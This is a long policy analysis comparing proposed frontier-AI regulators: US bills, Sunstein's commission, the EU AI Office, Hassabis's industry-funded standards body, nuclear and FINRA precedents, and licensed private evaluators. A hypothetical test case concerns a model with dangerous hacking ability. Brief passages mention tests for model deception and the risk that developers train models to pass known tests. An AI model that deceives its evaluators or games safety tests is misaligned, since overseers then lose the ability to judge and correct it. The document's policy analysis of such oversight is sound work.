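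The bill's earlier draft would have formally established CAISI within the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The July bill instead gave the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes this official's rulemaking power as narrow, but the official would also receive incident reports and license verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the post appears in a single line of the definitions, although its holder has 180 days to write several sets of rules. The sponsors' November 2026 revision partly answers this criticism by providing for an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. The office could order developers to make corrections.

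Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published the outline of a rival SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes compulsory safety frameworks and incident reports, civil penalties, and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the legal text, so the hard question of how officials would establish such a danger remains open.

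In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a commission of five members under a chair, because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives than a single head. The commission would investigate companies, write rules after weighing costs and benefits, impose penalties and issue emergency orders. Courts could review most of its decisions. It might also have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation. Sunstein is unsure whether it should license models or take funding from AI companies. He would like it to be independent of the president but doubts that the Supreme Court would allow this. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has also proposed an independent agency.

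| Proposal | Host | Leadership | Trigger | Powers | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Unnamed agency | Not specified | 10²⁵ operations plus a size test | Fines; bans on further releases; limits on existing models in extreme cases | Stays unless federal law is at least as strong |
| Sunstein's commission | New commission | Five members with a chair | Not specified | Rules, penalties, emergency orders; licensing undecided | Not addressed |
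| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Under Secretary (July text) | 10²⁶ operations; more duties for larger firms | Rules, fines through courts; correction orders (November revision) | July text bars new state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Not named in the sponsors' announcement | Not named there | Frontier models | Penalties, emergency orders | States may go further |

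Other members of Congress would give the power to departments that already deal with dangerous things. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department before a model reaches the market. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that a House bill from Ted Lieu and others would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies. The bills differ partly because the Energy Department has experience with nuclear secrets and Homeland Security with emergencies.

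An emergency power is easier to justify than a permit system because officials would rarely use it. But it mainly suits a model that is already causing visible trouble. If the danger is a stolen copy or released weights, ordering the developer to shut down its own service would come too late.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union already has such a regulator. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose AI models under the 2024 AI Act. Developers' duties for these models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

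The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate other models with comparable abilities and raise or lower the threshold. This is more flexible than the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

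Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking their safeguards, and must reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that follows the code can show more simply that it obeys the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Under the code, companies report a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office at about the time they release the model.

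Developers don't need the office's permission to release a model. If the office has doubts about a model, it can demand documents, and if those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a company that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

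The AI Office can act on its own findings, unlike the agency in the strictest version of Anthropic's plan. A scientific panel of independent experts can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model, which can prompt an evaluation. The AI Board, with one representative from each member state, advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. The office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model, but the Board has no veto.

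National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications, while the AI Office supervises the underlying general-purpose models. This division makes sense in principle, since 27 countries would struggle to evaluate the same frontier model separately. It is harder to apply when a product goes wrong and nobody knows whether the fault lies in the product or the model. The AI Office already supervises a product if the same company made the product and its model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to strengthen the AI Office's central role and extend it to AI within very large online platforms and search engines. It also proposed to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and later still for AI inside regulated products.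 The proposed delays did not include the start of enforcement against frontier developers.

By December 2026, the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge them. European experience with online platforms suggests formal cases will be slow. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, and imposed its first fine two years later. A frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time. The office's informal influence may therefore matter more, since a developer that knows the office can demand access and impose a fine has a reason to answer its questions early.

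### The aviation, drug and nuclear analogies

Amodei prefers to compare the regulator to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He wants it to have the power to block a model, as the FAA can ground aircraft, but to work faster than the FAA, which commonly takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft.

The FAA's tests work because engineers know a great deal about why aircraft crash. They have agreed how much load a wing should bear and what should happen if an engine fails. There is no similar agreement about how much hacking ability to allow in a model, or how often its safeguards may fail. A regulator could choose a limit, and perhaps should, but it would be judging what risk is acceptable with much less evidence than the FAA has.

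Aviation also shows how a strong regulator can fail. The FAA delegates many checks to employees of the manufacturers, because they know the aircraft best. When it certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, it did not fully understand a flight-control system that Boeing had changed during development. Two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019 only after China, the EU and others had done so. The FAA had all the legal power it needed but lacked information, which an AI regulator would also have to get largely from the companies.

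The FDA places the burden of proof on drug companies, expecting them to show that a drug is safe and effective for a particular use. A frontier model has no particular use, so no trial could cover everything customers might do with it. Regulators could still ask a narrower question, such as whether the model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon. The FRONTIER Act's balance of benefits and risks resembles the FDA's approach, but a drug's benefits and harms usually fall on the same patient, whereas a hacking model benefits its customers and may harm strangers.

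An earlier stage of drug regulation offers a closer match. A company that wants to begin testing a new drug on people sends its plan to the FDA and may start after 30 days, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". The FDA has a deadline and the power to stop the work, but doesn't have to certify that the drug is safe. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement for model releases. This would suit a young science better than full approval, though an understaffed agency might let the 30 days pass without finishing its review.

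Sunstein names the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one of his precedents, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) takes the nuclear comparison further by proposing that government agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities, and require safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as the nuclear commission stations inspectors at power plants. This is close to Amodei's idea of embedded evaluators, except that the government would write the hazard scale.

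If AI systems come to resemble weapons-grade material more than aircraft, Amodei expects that harsher rules than those he proposed in June will be necessary. The nuclear analogy is weakest on copying, because a thief can copy a model's weights and a developer can publish them, while a reactor stays where it was built.

### Could licensing stall the industry?

Nuclear power is also the favourite example of people who fear licensing. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first such approval since 1978. Critics argue that slow and unpredictable licensing made reactors too expensive to build, so the United States burned more coal and gas. An AI regulator might similarly delay better medicines, or software that protects hospitals from attack. Officials get blamed for accidents but rarely for benefits that never arrive, so they have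 a reason to be too cautious.

Licensing probably contributed to the decline in American reactor building, but it doesn't explain it alone. American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive. The Vogtle reactors ran about seven years late and cost more than double the original estimate, and much of the delay and extra cost came after the commission had licensed them. France also licensed its reactors, and it built most of its fleet in about 15 years.

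AI differs from nuclear power in two ways that matter for regulation. Evaluating a model costs little compared with training it, so compliance is unlikely to make frontier AI unaffordable. But delays matter more for AI, because a reactor delayed by a year can still run for decades, while a model held back for a year may be obsolete. This is a reason to give the regulator short deadlines and a limited list of risks. Amodei seems to recognise the danger of delay. In the essay where he calls for an FAA for AI, he also complains that the FDA's pessimistic assumptions will slow down the drugs that AI helps to discover. He thinks the balance between caution and speed differs in the two cases because AI itself presents new dangers, while drug regulators are likely to face a large number of good products.

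### Who can afford to comply?

Binding rules could also favour the biggest developers, as some critics fear. A large company can spread the cost of audits and security over billions of dollars in sales, and its staff may help officials design the tests. This is one reason some people distrust Anthropic's enthusiasm for regulation.

The sponsors usually respond by exempting small companies. Few start-ups spend $1 billion a year on AI research, and for one that does, the cost of an evaluation is small. The FRONTIER Act's tiers also apply the most expensive duties only to the richest developers. An earlier Senate bill for an AI Safety Review Office, which the U.S. Congress did not pass, stated that the rules should not keep new companies out of the market.

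But exemptions can leave out developers of dangerous models. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer needs both high revenue and high spending to count as large. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion and had no revenue would be exempt from the safety framework and the annual audit, however dangerous its model was. Anthropic's version would cover that laboratory, because high spending alone meets its size test. Legislators could cover such a laboratory and still protect newcomers by dropping the revenue requirement and paying for smaller developers' evaluations from public funds.

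A company about to cross a size threshold would still face new duties just as it began to challenge the leaders, and might slow its growth or sell itself to a larger rival to avoid them. The FRONTIER Act softens this by giving newly qualifying developers 90 days before the larger duties apply. It is hard to say how much the remaining burden would matter, but at this scale the cost of chips and researchers is probably a much greater barrier to entry than any regulator.

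### The test case

Under Anthropic's framework, the finding on day 12 would not be enough to justify blocking the model. The testers have shown that the model can break into well-defended networks, but the agency's fourth ground for blocking a model requires a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working. An independent evaluator would have to attack those safeguards in the remaining 18 days.

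If the evaluator concludes that the safeguards fail, the agency can seek a ban. In the version that relies on courts, the agency would ask for a fast hearing or a temporary order. Anthropic's wording refers to models "as deployed", so the developer might argue that the agency must wait until the release. A legislature could easily fix this by including planned releases. If the evaluator is satisfied with the safeguards but the agency's own experts aren't, the strictest version of the framework lets the release go ahead.

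The evaluator is also quite likely to run out of time in this case. Too little time for a proper evaluation is one of the four grounds for action, so the agency could seek a delay on day 30 without proving that the model is dangerous. This may be the most useful feature of Anthropic's plan, because it stops a developer from benefiting from a rushed review.

The FRONTIER Act would work less well in this case. The July text defines a critical safety incident as an event such as stolen weights, actual harm or loss of control. A dangerous ability found in a test doesn't qualify, so the 72-hour deadline would not apply, and the developer could wait until the day of release to publish its report on the model. A licensed verifier could alert the government sooner, but only a very large developer has to hire one. Once the Office of AI Security knew about the problem, it could order the developer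 to correct the safeguards under the November revision.

In the EU, the AI Office would probably know about the model, because the developer has to notify the Commission when the training passes 10²⁵ operations. The developer would not have to wait for approval. After the finding on day 12, the office could ask for the test results and start discussing the safeguards with the developer. To do a full evaluation, it would have to consult the AI Board and formally request access, and 18 days is very little time for that. Lawyers could also dispute how far the office can restrict a model before it reaches the European market, since most of the Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on that market.

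If the parties still disagreed on day 30, the developer could release the model in Europe, at some risk to itself. The office could continue its evaluation and, if it confirmed a serious risk, have the model restricted or withdrawn. The developer might instead launch elsewhere first to avoid a European fine, but an attacker abroad could still use the model against European networks.

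## An industry-funded body under government supervision

In an essay published on 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis also proposes a body that could eventually keep a frontier model off the American market. It would be a new standards body outside the government that tests models under federal oversight, with AI companies providing most of its funding.

### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis wants independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on the board. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he described an independent majority that would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, alongside members from industry and government. He gives no budget in his essay, but says funding must be substantial to pay for world-class staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

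The body would choose a set of benchmarks (standard tests that produce comparable scores) and decide what scores make a model "frontier-class". The rules would apply to developers of frontier-class models from any country, whether or not they published the weights. Hassabis expects companies to want the frontier label because it carries prestige. But the label would also bring scrutiny and possible delay, so a developer close to the threshold might prefer to score slightly lower. A model built only for hacking could do badly on general benchmarks, so the body would need specialised benchmarks too.

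At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception, and would check that people can still read a model's written reasoning. Developers would help write the early tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret from developers, so that developers could not train models to pass them. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help where national security was at stake.

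Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say when this requirement would begin or who would decide that the tests were ready. He also doesn't say who could call for the essay's most drastic measure, a coordinated slowdown in development among the frontier labs. Competitors that agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, so the labs would probably want explicit legal protection before taking part.

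### Why not use a government agency?

A private body can pay its staff more than a federal agency can. FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator that Hassabis takes as his model, sets its own salaries rather than following federal pay scales. The government has struggled to keep even the head of its own testing institute, CAISI. Chris Fall resigned as director in July after about three months, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). The administration had already replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. An industry-funded body could hire people like Burns without asking the White House, although it would have to manage their ties to developers itself.

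The body could also start sooner. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted it working before the end of 2026, which is conceivable because a voluntary scheme doesn't need an act of Congress.

The idea also had unusually broad political support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a Trump adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, thought it had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. Kahn suggests the administration, which had repeatedly rejected licensing, would also like a scheme that industry pays for and joins voluntarily at first.

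Some supporters care more about limiting the president's control. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. How well an industry-funded body would resist political pressure depends on who supervises it, and Hassabis's essay doesn't name an agency.

### How FINRA works

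FINRA has much more legal power than the term "self-regulation" suggests. With few exceptions, American firms that trade securities for the public must join it, and it has more than 3,000 members. Members must pay fees that depend on factors such as revenue and staff size. A firm that dislikes an examination can't stop paying unless it leaves the business.

FINRA writes rules for its members but must file them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which usually invites public comment and then approves or rejects them. The SEC has 45 days to decide and can extend this to up to 240. Hassabis's plan to revise tests every quarter could not work on that timetable. Some minor rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and Congress could treat AI tests the same way, but the supervising agency would then review the body's most important decisions only after they had taken effect.

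FINRA's examiners visit the riskiest firms about once a year and others at least every four years. They can demand records and testimony. If they find a breach, FINRA can fine or expel the firm and bar individuals from the industry. The firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Hassabis's proposal copies FINRA's industry funding and federal supervision, but its voluntary phase leaves out nearly everything that lets FINRA compel its members.

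| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's body | Needs new law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary review, later a condition of US release | Yes, once compulsory |
| Funding | Compulsory fees | Mostly from industry, method unspecified | Only for a compulsory levy |
| Rules | SEC approves most of them | Body sets the tests; approval process unspecified | Yes, if the tests bind companies |
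| Examinations | Legal right to records and testimony | Tests of models that developers submit | Yes, for a right of access |
| Discipline | Fines, suspensions, expulsion | Later, no US release without a pass | Yes |

Congress has given the SEC an explicit legal right to hand powers to self-regulatory organisations, and it has created similar arrangements for futures trading and for the reliability of the electricity grid, each under a different agency. Kahn's claim that the SEC is the only federal agency with such a right is therefore too narrow. But these laws apply to their own industries, and none of them would let an agency require AI developers to join a self-regulatory organisation. An executive order could not create that power. The June order doesn't help either, since it bans mandatory preclearance according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While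 Prioritizing Security*, though a president can easily revise or repeal it.

Even with a new law, the body might have trouble in court. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier examines this question in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He thinks that existing government systems can't detect the main AI risks or judge the companies' safeguards. American courts let private organisations help to regulate as long as a public agency stays in charge. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. A developer whose model failed the body's tests could make a similar argument. The supervising agency might therefore have to review each refusal quickly, so it would need its own AI experts, which the scheme was partly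 meant to avoid.

### What happened to the Treasury plan

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering something similar. The story, which Claims Journal reprinted as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent body that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

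The plan would have given Wall Street as well as Silicon Valley a part in setting safety standards. This could have improved on Hassabis's version, because banks are among the likely victims of AI hacking and so have a reason to want strict tests. But nobody had settled how to fund the body, which tests it would run or what the SEC would do. The SEC's expertise is in protecting investors, so it could check that a board had enough independent members but would struggle to judge the quality of a hacking test.

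The administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Progress had reportedly stopped by 28 August (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*).

Trump chose a looser arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

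The accord is self-regulation with no common tester and no supervising agency, so it lacks the features that make FINRA more than an industry association. It mentions that laws or regulations may follow. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Treasury plan seems to have gone no further.

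### Five unresolved questions

The stalled plan left the difficult design choices unmade. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, set out five of them. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so both know the agencies that would have to work with such a body. They and Duffy think a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable answer if its founders can settle these questions:

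- Can it be independent of the companies that fund it? FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry ones, but critics worry that the public members acquire conflicts of interest over time.
- How will it handle secrets? Its findings could help an attacker, and its access to every developer's unreleased models would make it a target for foreign spies. If the intelligence agencies take too much control, it stops being a public safety body. If they stay out altogether, dangerous abilities may go unexamined.
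- Who will accept its judgments? Allied governments may not want an American industry-funded body to set international standards, and the public may distrust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
- Can it get the models and the people? Companies currently grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, and they employ much of the available talent.
- Can it measure what it needs to? Models outgrow benchmarks, test results often come without any estimate of uncertainty, and a certificate may stop being accurate when the developer updates the model.

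Nguyen and colleagues' main answer is to split the work three ways and fund each part separately. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for infrastructure, meaning testing tools that every evaluator could use, perhaps through the benchmarking group MLCommons. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. For example, the research organisation RAND could contribute its experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights.

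This is a better safeguard than the board alone. A company that pays for the definition of "safe" might get one that suits its own model, but helping to pay for a testing tool gives it little influence over the result. Nguyen and colleagues don't say where the neutral money would come from, though. If taxpayers provided it, the scheme would lose some of its political appeal, and Congress could cut the budget. Philanthropists might have their own ties to AI companies.

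They would also put funding and access to models in the same multi-year agreements, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. The access would include models that developers use only internally, which Hassabis's review before release could miss. They also want the body to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a test of one model at one moment goes out of date. This is harder to combine with Hassabis's plan, because its compulsory phase depends on deciding whether a particular model should go on sale, and a certificate for good processes doesn't settle that.

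### Brokers and nuclear operators

Critics of FINRA say that it is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, considers its fines too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply fully. Kahn also cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA gave the label to none in the first year it had this power, but SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG's clients include securities litigators, who may benefit from criticism of brokers, and FINRA may have had information that SLCG didn't. Still, in an industry with thousands of firms, it is surprising that FINRA restricted none.

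Nuclear power offers a more encouraging precedent. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities, and the team grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. At an annual meeting, the head of INPO tells the utilities' chief executives how the plants performed, so an executive whose plant got a bad grade has to face colleagues who understand what it means.

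These colleagues also have a strong interest in the result. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every reactor in the country. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the operators "hostages of each other". Most utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to one another. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, which gives poor performers a financial reason to improve.

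In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor shut down automatically in response to a fault about seven times a year. By 2010 the typical number was zero. INPO was not solely responsible for this improvement, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Both organizations also failed to notice that acid was eating through the top of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, until workers found the hole in 2002.

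Peer pressure also worked much better with a regulator behind it. INPO repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, without much success. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's leadership much more harshly, and the company's top executives left.

Frontier AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are few developers, and a disaster at one could bring harsh rules for all of them. But they compete for the same customers, and a safety finding about one developer's model might show its rivals how the model works. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill wanted the oil industry to copy INPO, but recognized that this would be difficult because oil companies also compete with one another and guard their technology.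 A frontier developer might also gain customers if a rival had to delay a release, so its criticism of that rival would be less credible than one utility's criticism of another in a different state.

INPO's record is therefore better evidence for adding an industry body alongside a regulator than for replacing the regulator with one. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, draws a similar conclusion from the history of finance and warns against a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. The coalition behind ARI's September letter to the Senate goes further and argues that technology companies can't be trusted to set safety rules at all.

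### The Frontier Model Forum

The AI industry already has a joint safety organisation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes guidance on topics such as evaluations and security, and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models.

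Like INPO, the forum lets specialists from competing companies exchange information. However, it doesn't inspect its members or grade their models, and it can't penalise them. Developers can release models without joining, and no public agency approves the forum's guidance or hears complaints about it. To turn the forum into Hassabis's standards body, its members would have to give outsiders control of the board and let the organisation test their models. Congress would have to make membership compulsory, authorise penalties and assign a public agency to supervise the body.

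### Bengio's objection

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads research at the AI safety non-profit LawZero, objects to making review voluntary at first. Kahn reports that Bengio understands the pragmatic case for this but wants both "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory review and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

Hassabis promises that formal rules "could quickly follow" but doesn't set out the steps. The companies would help to write the first tests, and they could argue for years that the tests weren't yet reliable enough to be binding. The developers most likely to cause trouble could also decline to take part. A law could instead set a date on which review becomes compulsory unless Congress votes to postpone it. The voluntary phase would then serve as a trial period, and developers would have a reason to help fix bad tests before the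 deadline.

### The test case

In the voluntary phase, the standards body finds on day 12 that the model can break into well-defended networks. It tells the developer and, because hacking affects national security, the federal agencies that help with the tests. Hassabis doesn't say what the public would learn. Nguyen and colleagues would publish an unclassified rating, give the developer the confidential findings and classify the details of what the model can do.

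The body can spend the remaining 18 days attacking the safeguards, with better-paid staff and more computing power than a government institute might have. But if the developer still disagrees on day 30, it can release the model. The other companies could urge it to wait, though it might suspect them of wanting time to catch up. After the release, Hassabis would expect the developer to work with the body on any critical vulnerabilities.

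In the compulsory phase, the model can't go on sale in the United States until it passes. The result depends on what the test measures. If the body sets a limit on hacking ability itself, the model has failed by day 12 and better filters won't help. If the body tests the version that customers will use, the model can still pass if the developer shows that its safeguards hold. Hassabis's essay mostly discusses tests of what models can do and doesn't settle which of these the body should use.

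It also doesn't say what happens if the review is unfinished on day 30. A rule that models must pass implies that the model should wait, but the developer would say that the body had used up its 30 days. The board would have to decide, and any members from rival companies should not vote. The developer could then appeal to the supervising agency and the courts. Meanwhile, it could release the model abroad, since the requirement covers only the American market.

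## Licensed private evaluators

Hassabis's standards body would be the only one of its kind, so if its tests were poor, no other body would be running better ones. An older proposal would license several competing private testers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Governments would set the results AI companies must achieve, and every regulated company would have to hire a licensed organisation to make sure it achieves them.

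### How a regulatory market works

The government starts by setting an outcome but doesn't prescribe how to achieve it. For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum number of serious crashes per million miles.

Firms and non-profits that want to act as "private regulators" then apply for a licence in each country where they plan to work. The government licenses several in each field. Their methods can include monitoring hardware, risk-assessment tools and procedures for handling complaints.

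The developer chooses a licensed private regulator and pays for its services. Private regulators can compete on price or on how little they disrupt the developer's work, but Clark and Hadfield don't want them to compete on how well they achieve the public goal. The government sets the level that all of them must achieve. This only works if officials can tell when a private regulator is falling short.

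In Clark and Hadfield's version, the private regulator directly regulates the companies that hire it. Most later proposals give it the smaller job of evaluating companies independently and reporting its findings to the government, the public or both. If its work is bad, the government takes away its licence, and its clients have to find another evaluator.

### The case for competition

A single agency tends to settle on one way of testing, and if that method misses a kind of deception, the agency will miss it in every model. Several evaluators would probably try different methods, and one that invented a cheaper or more reliable test could win business with it. They could also pay market salaries and hire outside experts. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier AI, would let an evaluator subcontract part of an assessment to specialists as long as it stayed responsible for the whole.

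Hadfield and Clark's later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), also argues that private regulators could tailor their services to countries with different requirements without coordinating with one another. A firm licensed in Washington, London and Tokyo could test a model once and report against each country's limits, without waiting for the three governments to agree on a standard. The idea also appeals to some people who dislike regulation. The paper cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had long wanted to leave AI rules to the industry but argued in 2024 for a market in AI testing companies.

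The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that a private market is worth building for so few companies. The American government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many for officials to check themselves. There are only about five frontier developers, so officials could do the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner and more independently than private assessors. The institute accepts that the work could grow as developers produce more versions and use more models internally. That growth has arguably begun, since CAISI has already completed dozens of evaluations.

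A harder problem is how to measure outcomes. Officials can count car crashes and tighten the rules if there are too many, but they can't wait to count catastrophes. The FRONTIER Act instead weighs expected benefits against catastrophic risk, and each licence applicant would propose its own benchmarks for judging this, so two honest evaluators could easily disagree about the same model. *Regulatory Markets* concedes that the approach won't work in all circumstances, and catastrophic risk may be a case where it works badly.

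### California's voluntary version

California passed the first law of this kind, SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates a voluntary scheme, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office. The law calls its evaluators independent verification organisations (IVOs).

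The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending one. There may well be no IVOs before then. Applicants will have to describe their staff's qualifications and the tests they plan to use. Grounds for suspension will include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports, poor records and weak cybersecurity. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

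Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and the scheme rewards them less for doing so than its supporters first planned. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) tracks the changes. In one 2025 version, the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. This would have given developers good reason both to seek certification and to choose the body that gave it most easily. Legislators dropped the presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but doesn't settle it.

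Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. MLex (2026) called the two laws a first step towards future audit requirements. That seems right, because IVOs would already exist if a later law required developers to hire one.

### A think tank for auditors

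The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is trying to build demand for audits before any law requires them. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies shouldn't "grade their own homework", as Fortune (2026) put it. The Decoder reported that it had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Brundage hopes business customers and insurers will insist on audits if governments don't.

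AVERI is a think tank, not an auditing firm. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says it aims to work out how to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". Its main publication so far, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), has co-authors from dozens of organisations and proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit proves. The levels range from a time-limited look at particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive its auditor. An appendix covers the risks of letting the audited company pay for the audit, and the alternatives.

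### The federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is a stricter version. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), it was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Under the July text, the largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed evaluator, also called an IVO, for continuous assessment. The evaluator could see unredacted records on request and question staff. It would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months and describe any limits on its access.

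Two provisions in the July text should discourage leniency. The evaluator would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't read it first and ask for a softer version. An evaluator would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

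Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that Congress's auditor would report every year on whether the evaluators were still independent of the AI industry. In comments published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" but asked for improvements. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted an industry complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft.

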